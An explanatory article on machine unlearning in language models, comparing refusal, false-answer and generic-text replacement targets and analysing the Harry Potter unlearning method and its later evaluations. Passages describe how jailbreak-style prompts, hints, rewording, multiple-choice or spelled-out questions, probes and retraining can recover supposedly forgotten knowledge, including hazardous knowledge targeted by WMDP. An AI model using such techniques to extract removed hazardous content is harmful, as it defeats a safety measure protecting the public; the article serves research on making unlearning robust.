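# How the Replacement Target in Unlearning Shapes the Breadth of Forgetting

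## What is a replacement target, and how is the breadth of forgetting tested?

Machine unlearning is the removal of chosen content from a trained model. In a large language model, the content might be a private person's details, a copyrighted novel or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Developers usually remove it by training the model a little further on material made for the purpose. Many methods teach the model to give a different output in place of the unwanted one. This output, called the replacement target, can be an "I don't know", an invented answer or bland generic wording.

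A model that has stopped answering one question may still give the answer when the question is reworded. The breadth of forgetting is how far the loss extends beyond the trained wording without affecting knowledge the model should keep. It is not obvious how much the choice of target affects this breadth.

### Why not simply retrain?

The cleanest way to make a model forget a document is to delete the document from the training data and retrain from scratch. This would achieve what Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, call exact unlearning, where the model is indistinguishable from one that never trained on the data. Few people can afford to do this with a large model. It is also hard to find every document to delete, because a model may have learned a single fact from many of them, as Jin, Cao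 and colleagues (2024) point out in *RWKU*. Developers therefore use approximate unlearning, in which they adjust the existing model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), aiming to make it behave roughly as a retrained model would.

Some of the demand for unlearning is legal, since European data-protection law gives people a right to be forgotten. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) give the example of a private individual who appears in one Wikipedia article and wants a model to stop answering questions about them. Some of the demand is about safety. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) note that developers guard against misuse mainly by training models to refuse harmful requests, and that users can defeat this training with specially crafted prompts called jailbreaks. They argue that even a jailbreak could not extract knowledge a model has unlearned.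 This argument holds only if the forgetting is broad. If the knowledge is gone only from the wording the developers trained on, a user can get it by asking a different question, without a jailbreak.

### The forget loss and the retain loss

Most methods start from two collections of text. The forget set holds the passages or question-answer pairs whose content the model should lose. The retain set holds material, often close in topic, on which the model should stay as it was. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the general problem as

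$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\ell_f$ for a loss on the forget set $D_f$, $\ell_r$ for a loss on the retain set $D_r$, and $\lambda \geq 0$ for the weight that retention gets. The retain loss is usually one of two things. It can be the ordinary prediction loss, which keeps training the model on correct retain answers, or it can be a penalty (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) for drifting from the original model's predictions on retain text. With $\lambda$ at zero, nothing in the formula protects the rest of the model's knowledge.

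The replacement target, if there is one, is part of the forget loss. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes targeted from untargeted unlearning by whether training specifies the output on forget-set questions. Targeted unlearning does, while untargeted unlearning only makes the original answer less likely and leaves open what replaces it.

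Gradient ascent (GA) is the plainest untargeted method. Write $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$. Ordinary training raises this probability, and GA reverses the direction by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so this loss can keep falling long after the model has lost the answer, and the model then loses its general ability to write as well. In one of Maini and colleagues' examples, a model trained with this ascent and a retain penalty answered a question about a novelist's future plans with a phrase that broke down into "running running running".

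Negative preference optimization (NPO) puts a brake on the same idea. It compares the current model with a frozen copy from before unlearning, $p_{ref}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{NPO} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{ref}(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-t})$ and $\beta$ is a setting that the developer picks. If $r$ is the ratio of the new probability to the old one, the expression inside the average simplifies to $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r^\beta)$, which approaches zero as $r$ shrinks. Its gradient is GA's gradient times $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start, $r$ and this multiplier both equal 1, so NPO and GA begin with the same step. The multiplier then falls slowly. *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) uses $\beta = 0.1$, and at that value the answer has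 to become ten billion times less likely before the multiplier drops to 0.18. Because the probability of a whole answer is a product over its tokens (the word-sized or smaller chunks that a model reads and writes), each token in a twenty-token answer only has to become about three times less likely on average.

Other untargeted methods act on the model's internal activations rather than directly on its output probabilities. For example, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the activations on forget-set text toward a random vector.

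The simplest targeted method is fine-tuning toward the target with cross-entropy, the standard prediction loss. When the target is a refusal, researchers usually call it IDK, for "I don't know":

$$\mathcal{L}_{IDK} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f,\; t \in D_{IDK}}\big[-\log p_\theta(t \mid x)\big]$$

In Maini and colleagues' version, the set $D_{IDK}$ contains 100 phrasings of the same refusal, but the formula also applies when the target $t$ is an invented answer. The loss doesn't include the original answer, which becomes less likely only because training raises the probability that the reply opens with the target's words instead.

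Direct preference optimization (DPO) names both. It takes the target $t$ as the preferred response and the original answer $y$ as the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(t \mid x)}{p_{ref}(t \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{ref}(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Removing the term with $t$ gives NPO. The full loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so the model can reduce it by raising the probability of the target, lowering that of the original answer, or both.

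Papers use method names inconsistently, so rows marked "DPO" in two results tables may test different targets. Maini and colleagues use "Preference Optimization" for cross-entropy toward "I don't know", and Wang and colleagues print that same loss under the heading DPO. Jin and colleagues run actual DPO with fabricated descriptions of a person as the preferred text, while Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, run it with refusals as the preferred text.

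### Three kinds of target for one question

Take the question "What was Stephen King's first published novel?" The correct answer is *Carrie*, from 1974.

A refusal target trains the model to reply "I don't know" or "I cannot provide information on that." It takes little work to prepare, since one set of refusals serves every question in the forget set. The known risk is over-refusal, where the model starts declining questions outside the forget set. Refusals also differ greatly from what the model would otherwise write. Mekala and colleagues think this difference forces larger changes to the weights, and they connect it with the instability Maini and colleagues saw when they tried the full DPO loss with refusals.

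An alternative-answer target is a plausible but false reply, such as "Stephen King's first published novel was *The Salt Orchard*", with an invented title. Mekala and colleagues produce these targets by prompting the model to change the facts in the true answer to each question. They generate several per question so that the model doesn't become confident in one falsehood. The argument for such targets is that they resemble the answers an ignorant model gives anyway. When Yuan and colleagues tested a model that had never seen the forget set, GPT-4o judged 74% of its replies to the forget questions to be hallucinations, meaning plausible but wrong. One drawback, which Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, is that answers invented one at a time can contradict each other, so that one training example puts King's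 birthplace in Beijing and another puts it in Tokyo.

A generic-label target works on running text instead of question-answer pairs. Suppose the forget set contains the sentence "Stephen King's first published novel was *Carrie*." At each position, training replaces the correct next token with one that a model with no knowledge of King might have predicted. After "novel was", that could be "a", as in "a modest success". The model learns to continue with generic text rather than to profess ignorance or assert a particular false title. Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich built this kind of target in 2023 to make a model forget the Harry Potter books.

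According to *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026), a good unlearning target should specify both a response and a scope, so that the model can tell what the unlearning task covers. A stock refusal, a false title and a generic continuation each supply a response but no scope. The model has to infer the scope from the examples in the forget and retain sets, so it is likely to have trouble with questions that resemble neither.

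### The same fact in other forms

Researchers test breadth by asking for the forgotten fact in forms that the unlearning data did not contain. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark around rephrasings, aliases, reversed relations and one-hop reasoning. Ye, Zhang and Wu used fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice questions, and added one that makes the model spell its answer out. Applied to King, the forms look like this:

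| Question form | Example | Reply that shows the fact survives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained wording | What was Stephen King's first published novel? | *Carrie* |
| Rephrased | Which novel was Stephen King's debut? | *Carrie* |
| Alias for the subject | What was Stephen Edwin King's first published novel? | *Carrie* |
| Reversed relation | Whose first published novel was *Carrie*? | Stephen King |
| One-hop reasoning | In what year did Stephen King's first published novel come out? | 1974 |
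| Fill-in-the-blank | Stephen King's first published novel was ____. | *Carrie* |
| Multiple choice | Which was Stephen King's first published novel? A. *Misery* B. *Carrie* C. *The Shining* D. *It* | B |
| Spelled out | What was Stephen King's first published novel? Answer one letter at a time. | C, a, r, r, i, e |

Replacing a name with an alias can change a question's meaning. King also wrote as Richard Bachman, but Bachman's first novel was *Rage*, in 1977, so a question about King's first novel would have a different answer if it used the pen name.

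A reversed question puts the forgotten answer in the prompt, so a model that has only learned never to write "Carrie" can still name King, even if it passes every test that asks for the title. A one-hop question doesn't ask for the title, but the model needs the link from King to *Carrie* to reach the date, unless it knows the date of King's debut as a separate fact. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) goes further with indirect questions that leave out the subject's name. For King, one might be "What was the debut novel of the man who wrote *The Shining*?"

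Multiple-choice questions and prompts to spell out the answer test whether a model can still give an answer without producing its usual tokens. Unlearning on text about Stephen King can make the tokens for "Carrie" less likely, but it does not suppress the letter B as an answer label or the separate letters of the title. Multiple-choice questions also seldom include "I don't know" as an option, which leaves little room for a refusal. A model that knows nothing will still get a four-option question right a quarter of the time by guessing.

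Whether the model should fail all of these depends on what the developer set out to remove. Maini and colleagues distinguish forgetting a whole entity from forgetting the answer to one specific question. Every row of the table is a fair test if the aim is to forget Stephen King. But if the aim is to forget only which of his novels came first, the publication date of *Carrie* is arguably a fact about the book that the model may keep, and a correct answer to the one-hop question is harder to interpret. Rephrasings don't raise this problem, so they are the least disputable test.

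### What the scores measure

Answer probability measures how likely the model is to produce the true answer, whatever it actually writes. Maini and colleagues compute $P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}$, where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the answer $a$, so that long answers don't score low just because of their length. It detects cases where the model replies with something else but *Carrie* remains nearly as likely as before. But if a model refuses by starting almost every reply with "I", *Carrie* becomes an unlikely first word, so a low score alone doesn't show that the model has lost the knowledge.

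ROUGE measures word overlap with a reference answer. The usual variant, ROUGE-L recall, finds the longest sequence of reference words that appear in the reply in the same order, gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the reference. If the reference is "His first published novel was Carrie", the false reply "His first published novel was Rage" scores five out of six, while the correct one-word reply "Carrie" scores one out of six. Yuan and colleagues examined a model that had never seen the answers to the forget-set questions, and it still averaged 0.41 on them, so a score well above zero doesn't prove that a model remembers the answer.

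The entailment score is based on the facts in the replies instead of their wording. A separate model trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another, compares each reply with the true answer. The score is the share of replies that the model labels as implying the true answer. The model should label the reply "His first published novel was Rage" a contradiction.

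An LLM judge is another language model that receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and grades the reply. The judge in *Learning What to Forget* (2026) grades replies from 0 to 1 under fixed instructions. Judges can grade by different criteria, so it helps to check which one a study uses. Mekala and colleagues use GPT-4o mini to decide whether a reply on the forget set is sensible and consistent with the question, and a fluent but false reply easily meets that criterion.

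TOFU adds its own statistic, the truth ratio, which divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrase of the right one, with each probability adjusted for length as above. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the distribution of the unlearned model's ratios with that of a model trained without the forget set. TOFU calls the p-value "forget quality". Above 0.05, the test finds no significant difference between the two models' truth ratios.

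Recent work has become much stricter about how it combines scores from several forms of a question. *Learning What to Forget* takes the worst score over all paraphrases on the forget set but the average on the retain set, since a paraphrase can draw out a different but equally valid wording of a retained answer. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) found that testing only the original wording could understate what a model still answered by up to 43%, with RMU the extreme case. Peleg and colleagues turn each fact into direct, reversed and indirect questions with 15 variants apiece, and they count the fact as forgotten only if the judge finds it in none of the replies. This is the right standard for someone worried about leaks, but it is harsh for facts that are easy to guess, because one lucky guess in 45 attempts counts the same as remembering the fact.

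Multiple-choice accuracy can depend on whether the model's answer is taken to be the most probable letter or the option whose full text is most probable. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) fine-tuned unlearned models to try to bring the knowledge back. Accuracy returned to its original level when answers were scored by letter, but recovered less when they were scored by full text.

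### Three benchmarks

TOFU contains question-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors, with 20 pairs for each. Researchers train a model on all the pairs, then try to make it forget those about 2, 10 or 20 authors, called the forget set. Because the authors are invented, the model can only have learned about them from this training, and researchers can train a comparison model that never saw the forget set.

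RWKU tests unlearning on 200 famous people whom models already know about, including King. It has 13,131 probes of knowledge the model should forget and 11,379 probes of neighboring knowledge it should keep. The probes include fill-in-the-blank, multiple-choice, reversed and alias questions. Developers get only the name of the target, with no forget set or retain set to train on.

WMDP is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li and colleagues report 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) lists 3,668 in the public release. The aim of unlearning is to lower a model's accuracy on these questions while maintaining its scores on general tests.

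### Why the retain set needs the same question forms

A fall on the forget set is easy to produce. Almost any rough handling of the weights will do it, and a model that can no longer write English has forgotten Stephen King too. In their 2026 paper, Ye and colleagues therefore divide one loss by the other,

$$C_r = \frac{\Delta_r}{\Delta_f}$$

where $\Delta_f$ and $\Delta_r$ are the drops in accuracy on the forget and retain sets. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse questions about famous people, forget accuracy went from 0.923 to 0.517 and retain accuracy from 0.921 to 0.741. That is a cost of 0.44, or nearly half a point of collateral damage for every point of forgetting.

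The average doesn't show that the damage was mainly in retain questions in plain question-and-answer form, the form used in the refusal training. A model that has learned to decline any question that begins with "What was" and ends in "first published novel" would pass the King test perfectly. Asking "What was Agatha Christie's first published novel?" would reveal the problem, but a retain set made of multiple-choice questions would not. Fan and colleagues similarly find that MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that many papers use as their main check on side effects, misses a good part of the over-forgetting.

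Peleg and colleagues build two kinds of matched controls. The first copies the form of a forget-set question. If the forget set asks how many seconds after liftoff the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart, the retain set asks how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 meters. The second reuses a word from the forget set in an unrelated sense, such as in a question about the depth of the Challenger Deep. When they applied gradient ascent with a retain loss to a small Llama model, using an older training set without such controls, accuracy fell from 86% to 64% on general-knowledge questions and from 36% to 6% on questions that copied the form of the forget set.

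Methods have to be compared on each form of test separately, because a method can appear to forget broadly on one form when it is also suppressing answers it should keep. In the 2025 benchmark by Ye and colleagues, NPO reduced a Mistral model's probability of giving spelled-out answers by 80% on the forget set, more than any other method tested, but also by 72% on the retain set.

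## How did the Harry Potter method substitute generic text, and how far did the forgetting reach?

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) built their generic-label target starting from Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat, which they wanted to behave as if it had never been trained on the Harry Potter novels. Meta used more than 184,000 GPU-hours to train the model, while Eldan and Russinovich's fine-tuning took about half an hour on four GPUs.

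"Who's Harry Potter? Approximate Unlearning in LLMs" reports that gradient ascent gave poor results. Any English speaker can guess that the next word in "Harry Potter went up to him and said, 'Hello. My name is ___'" is "Harry", so punishing the model for guessing it mostly damages its grasp of the phrase "my name is". In "Harry Potter's two best friends are ___", the original model puts almost all its probability on "Ron" or "Hermione". Lowering the probability of "Ron" is slow because the gradient is small when the model is this confident, and once it has dropped, "Hermione" becomes the most likely answer.

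Training therefore has to give the model a replacement word that fits the sentence. Eldan and Russinovich had no model that hadn't been trained on the books, so they combined two ways of estimating what such a model would predict.

### Estimating what an ignorant model would write

Taking the books out of a model is hard, but putting more of them in is easy. Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned the original model on the forget text for three more passes. The resulting "reinforced" model is so steeped in Harry Potter that it completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione, though nothing in the prompt mentions wizards. The tokens whose scores went up during this extra training are the ones most closely linked to the books. If $v$ stands for a model's logits, the raw scores it gives to every possible next token before turning them into probabilities, the estimate is

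$$v_{generic} = v_{baseline} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(v_{reinforced} - v_{baseline}\right)$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so the formula lowers only the logits that rose. Eldan and Russinovich set $\alpha$ to 5, so a logit that rose by 2 is lowered by 10.

The formula has little effect where the original model already predicts the answer with near certainty, as it does for the names of Harry's best friends, because more training on the books barely changes those predictions. It can also backfire. If the original model ranks "Ron" just ahead of "Hermione" at some point in the story, and the reinforced model ranks them the other way round because it was trained further on the books, the formula lowers the score for "Hermione" and leaves "Ron" on top.

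The other estimate relies on a dictionary. Eldan and Russinovich gave GPT-4 random passages from the forget text and asked it to list the names and expressions specific to the books, each with a replacement that would still make sense in the passage. The dictionary had about 1,500 entries. Hogwarts became "Mystic Academy", Quidditch became "Skyball", Slytherin became "Serpent House" and Harry became "Jon". They made these swaps throughout the text, ran the original model on the result and recorded its predictions at each position.

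Eldan and Russinovich wanted to remove the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic" or "Hogwarts". They rejected swapping the vector that represents "Harry" so that the model treats the word as "Jon" everywhere, because this would only rename the boy. A user could make the same swap in the prompt, swap the names back in the reply, and get the whole story. Removing the link requires the model to see the real names during training and learn to continue as if they meant nothing special.

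### "Harry Potter studies"

After the dictionary swap, the words "Harry Potter studies" are about a boy called Jon. The original model might continue with "the", as in "the sciences", but it could still favor "magic" because the surrounding passage now mentions things like "Mystic Academy" and "Teleportation". In an example with invented numbers, the original model gives "magic" a logit of 7.5 and "the" a logit of 7. The reinforced model, given the same passage with the real names, gives "magic" 10 and "the" 6. "Magic" is 2.5 higher in the reinforced model, so it loses five times that difference, 12.5, and ends at −5. "The" did not rise, so it stays at 7 and becomes the label.

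Fine-tuning then uses the original text, "Harry Potter studies", as the input and "the" as the correct next token, with the ordinary prediction loss. In a real training passage about Ron, Hermione and Harry searching for a cup, the labels replaced "Harry" with "Jack", the start of "Ravenclaw" with "the", and "wands" with "gaze". The input kept the real names before each of these positions, so fine-tuning trained the model to predict generic text where the context most strongly suggested Harry Potter text.

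Eldan and Russinovich tracked the next-token probabilities for "Harry Potter studies" during fine-tuning:

| Next token | Before | 40 steps | 80 steps | 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| magic | 0.224 | 0.183 | 0.076 | 0.000 |
| at | 0.167 | 0.146 | 0.211 | 0.094 |
| the | 0.086 | 0.200 | 0.275 | 0.574 |
| law | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.034 | 0.027 |

"Magic" is gone by the end. "At" is harder to read, since the next words could be "Hogwarts" or "the local elementary school".

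Swapping names caused a problem. When the text reads "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", the swapped version makes the model predict "Jon" at the end, so the label would teach it that Harry introduces himself as Jon. Eldan and Russinovich found that models trained this way did write inconsistent stories. To fix this, they left repeated appearances of a dictionary term within the same block of text out of the loss, and they lowered the logits of the replacement names for terms that had already appeared.

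### What the model lost in 120 steps

The forget text contained 2.1 million tokens from the novels and another million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and wiki-style entries. All of it was running text, with no question-answer pairs.

To measure what the model still knew about the books, Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 write 300 prompts from random 300-word chunks of them, each inviting a completion that would reveal knowledge of the series. GPT-4 then graded the completions. One that revealed a name or detail unique to the books counted in full, and one that only brought in wizards or other typical themes unprompted counted a fifth as much. This "familiarity" score was 0.290 for the original model, 0.040 after 20 steps of fine-tuning and 0.007 from step 80 onward. A score of 0.007 is equivalent to about two of the 300 completions revealing a unique name or detail. A second score,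 based on the probability the model gave to book-specific tokens after 30 chosen prompts, fell from 0.244 to 0.006. Because GPT-4 was an unreliable grader, Eldan and Russinovich also checked the final model's completions by hand.

A model with a low familiarity score can still retain some knowledge. After a prompt about Harry feeling the scar on his ___, the original model predicted "forehead" with certainty. At step 120, "hand" was the most likely continuation, with a probability of 0.62, but "fore", the start of "forehead", was still second at 0.19.

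General ability suffered little. The table compares the original model with one unlearned by the full method and one unlearned by the dictionary alone ($\alpha = 0$). The dictionary-only settings were chosen to match the full method's familiarity score.

| Benchmark | Original | Full method | Dictionary alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-challenge | 0.440 | 0.414 | 0.40 |
| ARC-easy | 0.744 | 0.724 | 0.70 |
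| BoolQ | 0.807 | 0.796 | 0.79 |
| HellaSwag | 0.577 | 0.557 | 0.54 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.338 | 0.328 | 0.33 |
| PIQA | 0.767 | 0.760 | 0.75 |
| WinoGrande | 0.663 | 0.657 | 0.61 |

The dictionary can produce the forgetting by itself, but performance on other tasks then drops more. The biggest extra loss is on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out which of two people or things a sentence refers to. This may be because the method changes names. Using the reinforced model without the dictionary produced much less forgetting. With every setting Eldan and Russinovich tried, familiarity dropped by no more than a factor of 0.3, and the model could still identify Harry's best friends.

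They also found a few leaks. Asked for famous fictional schools, the unlearned model listed "Hogwarts School for Magic", which it placed in a nonexistent "Harry Hex" series. Asked for the wizarding insult for people with non-magical parents, it wrote "Mudblood". Eldan and Russinovich argue that all the leaked facts could be learned from Wikipedia without opening the novels, and they suspect that the leaks came from material about the franchise that their forget text didn't cover. They also warned that the method may have worked partly because of the books' unusual vocabulary, and that a textbook, with fewer invented words and more abstract ideas, could be harder to forget. They released the model and invited others to look for any remaining knowledge of the books.

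### Trivia questions

In an early check, *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) tested the released model on 1,000 questions about Harry Potter that GPT-4 had written, sampling 20 answers to each. Some answers contained every word of the reference answer and matched the facts in the novels. This suggests that some knowledge survived, though with 20 tries per question a few short answers could be correct by chance.

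Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) evaluated the released model much more thoroughly in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. They first measured its familiarity score, which was 0.09, or 77% below the original model's score. That is a large drop, but smaller than the reported 98% fall from 0.290 to 0.007. Part of the difference may be due to their use of a newer version of GPT-4 for grading.

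They then changed the prompts in several ways to see whether familiarity would come back:

- **Other languages.** They translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian. Both models scored much lower than in English, and the unlearned one stayed below the original. This suggests that the forgetting carried over, although Llama-2 is too weak in these languages for a firm conclusion.
- **Adversarial prompts.** Two prompts modeled on known jailbreaks raised the unlearned model's familiarity modestly.
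- **Hints.** A summary of the series, or the first few lines of the first book, also raised its familiarity and narrowed the gap with the original.
- **Retraining.** They fine-tuned both models on excerpts from the first three books. After 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the series, the unlearned model was close to where the original had been before any fine-tuning. Some of this was probably new learning, and separating it from recovered knowledge would take a control model that had never read the books.

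So far, the forgetting looks fairly broad. The model had learned to avoid Harry Potter content in prompts not used in training, and even in other languages. But Lynch and colleagues suspected that the familiarity score overstated the forgetting. To score high, a model has to write words that belong to the books, and the method trains it to write other words.

Lynch and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write 1,239 trivia questions, which they asked in two forms. In the binary-choice form, the model picked A or B, and the wrong option was either easy or hard to rule out. The gap between the two models shrank greatly in this form. Part of this is expected, because guessing gets half of the questions right and so narrows any difference. Lynch and colleagues also point out that answering with a letter requires no Harry Potter vocabulary.

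The short-answer questions are more damaging to the claim that the model forgot. To answer "What is the name of Harry Potter's owl?", the model has to produce "Hedwig", the sort of word it was trained to avoid. Yet the unlearned model did slightly better than the original on these questions, so the avoidance evidently must depend on the surrounding text. The model produces generic words in narrative passages, but direct questions seem to fall outside what the training covered. There are exceptions. In Eldan and Russinovich's own examples, the model answered "Who is Harry Potter?" by saying that he is a British actor, writer and director. But that is a single question about the most heavily retrained name, so the 1,239 trivia questions are better evidence.

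Lynch and colleagues also used probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from the model's internal activations. On the easy binary-choice questions, probes worked as well on the unlearned model as on the original, and on the hard ones the gap was small.

The model also forgot things it should have kept. Its familiarity fell in four of five related domains, including English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films. The released model's forgetting thus spread to related subjects in the kind of text it was trained on, but did not reach Harry Potter itself when the prompts were questions.

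It is debatable what the model should have forgotten. Eldan and Russinovich aimed to imitate a model trained on everything except the novels. Such a model would have been trained on many fan pages and reviews, so it would probably know that Harry's owl is called Hedwig. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an unlearning benchmark built partly on the same series, puts the novels in the forget set and pages from the Harry Potter fan wiki in the retain set, as knowledge to be kept. By that standard, some correct trivia answers are not failures. But Eldan and Russinovich's forget text included a million tokens of synthetic discussions and wiki-style entries, so they clearly wanted the model to forget more than the novels' prose. No interpretation of their goal explains why a model would lose knowledge of English mythology but still know Hedwig's name.

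### Changing the name back

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* that generic labels on running text can affect question answering. They kept the name swap, dropped the reinforced model and rebuilt the rest of the target.

They illustrate the target with Wilhelm Wattenbach, a 19th-century German historian. To make the model forget him, they replace his name in his Wikipedia page with that of an unknown person such as Paul Marston, and record what the original model predicts after "Paul Marston was born in". In their account, a model's knowledge of Wattenbach, $E$, affects both the text that mentions him, $X$, and what comes next, $Y$. An ignorant model's prediction is then an average over all the people Wattenbach might have been:

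$$p(Y \mid do(X = x)) = \sum_e p(Y \mid X = x, E = e)\, p(E = e)$$

The notation $do(X = x)$ means setting the text to $x$ by hand, so that it carries no information about who Wattenbach really was. Each replacement name supplies one term of the sum. Eldan and Russinovich's dictionary gives each name only one replacement, so it in effect uses a single term.

From this, Liu and colleagues derived three changes. They average the predictions for 20 replacement names. They instruct the model to "Complete the following passage about" the replacement person, which helps when the name clashes with other facts in the passage. Wherever the original model predicts the replacement name, they move that probability back to the real name. This last change is a more direct fix for Harry introducing himself as Jon than leaving words out of the loss. Without it, a model trained with famous people as replacements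 could change the subject mid-answer. When asked for the birth name of the actress Dany Robin, for example, it gave Donald Trump's.

They then train the model to match the whole averaged distribution on the original page, whereas Eldan and Russinovich used only the top-scoring token as the label.

They built a benchmark of 476 free-response questions about 100 real but little-known people, and used each person's Wikipedia page as the training text. They kept only questions that Llama-2-7B-chat, the model Eldan and Russinovich also used, could answer before unlearning. The table gives their unlearning score, which is higher when the reply shares fewer words with the true answer and when GPT-4 judges that it leaked no facts. They tested other languages with two people forgotten at a time, and tested aliases with the nine people who had an alias.

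| Training target | English | Spanish | French | Full name | Alias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name swap alone | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.4 | 72.2 | 86.2 |
| One replacement name, with the other changes | 87.1 | 83.7 | 88.1 | 86.0 | 89.1 |
| 20 replacement names, with all changes | 86.4 | 83.9 | 87.0 | 84.1 | 88.9 |
| The model's own refusals | 84.2 | 84.6 | 88.4 | 85.6 | 82.8 |

"Name swap alone" is Liu and colleagues' reconstruction of the Harry Potter method without its reinforced model, so it is probably weaker than the original. Even so, every version that trained only on encyclopedia text forgot a good deal when tested with questions. The high alias scores probably reflect what the model knew before unlearning, not better unlearning on aliases. It likely never knew as much about José Batlle y Ordóñez under his nickname, "Pepe Batlle", as under his full name, which appears in most of the training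 text. It may also have known less in French, its weaker language.

On these scores, the refusal target in the last row does about as well as the generic labels. But training on it required questions about each person, plus correctly answered questions about unrelated subjects to keep the model from refusing everything. The model still refused many questions it should have answered. The generic labels did less damage even without a retain set, because names that had not been swapped kept their usual predictions.

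When the model has to match an average of 20 different people's biographies, no particular answer stands out, and replies like "I don't know" become the most likely. With 20 names, the unlearned model apologized that it could find no information on Benedetto Varchi, a humanist, historian and poet. With one name, it called him a Swiss-Italian physician. The share of test replies that admitted ignorance rose from 49% with the name swap alone to 84%, though a single name with the other changes already reached 82%. So a generic label can produce either a refusal or an invented fact, depending on how it is built. The invented facts may be closer to real ignorance. On TOFU's fictitious authors, the single-name version matched a retrained model better, which fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that a model that never saw the material mostly makes up its answers.

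A difference in fame may explain why question answering suffered here but not in the Harry Potter model. Liu and colleagues chose people whose Wikipedia pages got fewer than 2,000 views a month, and left out celebrities because facts about them appear in so many documents. Harry Potter is far more famous, and a model that has seen Hedwig in thousands of reviews, quizzes and fan pages can still use what it learned there after a few passes over the novels. The changes to the target are a less likely explanation, because even the plain name swap affected question answering. The fame explanation remains a guess until someone tests both methods on both kinds of subject.

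Any name swap seems likely to have trouble when the name to be forgotten is the output. Liu and colleagues point out that their reasoning fails for a sentence like "Germany is the birth country of ___", because there is nothing in the input to replace. They suggest rewriting such text so that it starts with the person's name. They tested translations and aliases but not reversed questions, where the name is also the output.

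### Altered predictions without a dictionary

Other researchers kept the idea of training a model on a doctored version of its own predictions, which is known as self-distillation, and looked for easier ways to doctor them. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, simply subtract a constant $\gamma$ from the logit of the true next token $x_t$:

$$p_{adjusted} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(v_{original} - \gamma\, e_{x_t}\right)$$

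$e_{x_t}$ is a vector with a 1 at the true token and 0 everywhere else, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model then trains to match $p_{adjusted}$. Because this target is fixed, training stabilizes once the model reaches it, unlike with gradient ascent.

One test used GPT-Neo 125M, a small model, and text it had memorized. At $\gamma = 10$, a measure of verbatim recall fell from 0.202 to 0.019, and MAUVE, a measure of how natural the generated text is, fell from 0.718 to 0.450. NPO left more recall (0.038) and reduced MAUVE to 0.026. On a model ten times the size, the same setting reduced recall from 0.344 to 0.070 and barely affected MAUVE. The method worked better still when Dong and colleagues trained only on nouns and names.

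This is a crude way to imitate ignorance, however. Suppose the original model gives "Ron" a probability of 0.60, "Hermione" 0.38 and everything else 0.02. Subtracting 10 from the logit for "Ron" makes it about 22,000 times less likely relative to the rest, and "Hermione" goes up to 0.95. The same failure led Eldan and Russinovich to drop gradient ascent. The target is still the second guess of a model trained on the books. This hardly matters for preventing verbatim copying, and the method also removes facts better than this flaw would suggest. On the news articles in *MUSE*, Dong and colleagues report a better balance than GA or NPO between failing questions about the forgotten articles and answering questions about the others. In Liu and colleagues' test, the method scored 83.4 in English and 77.9 in Spanish, and its score changed little with aliases. Its replies were often confident inventions,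 such as calling Varchi a prominent artist and architect.

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, get the ignorant predictions by asking the model to play a beginner. They put a line such as "This text is written by a novice with no knowledge of bioweapons" before a passage and record the predictions. They then do the same with a line about a specialist, and shift the model's normal predictions by the ratio of the two:

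$$p_{target}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{p(x_t \mid \text{novice}, x_{<t})}{p(x_t \mid \text{expert}, x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}$$

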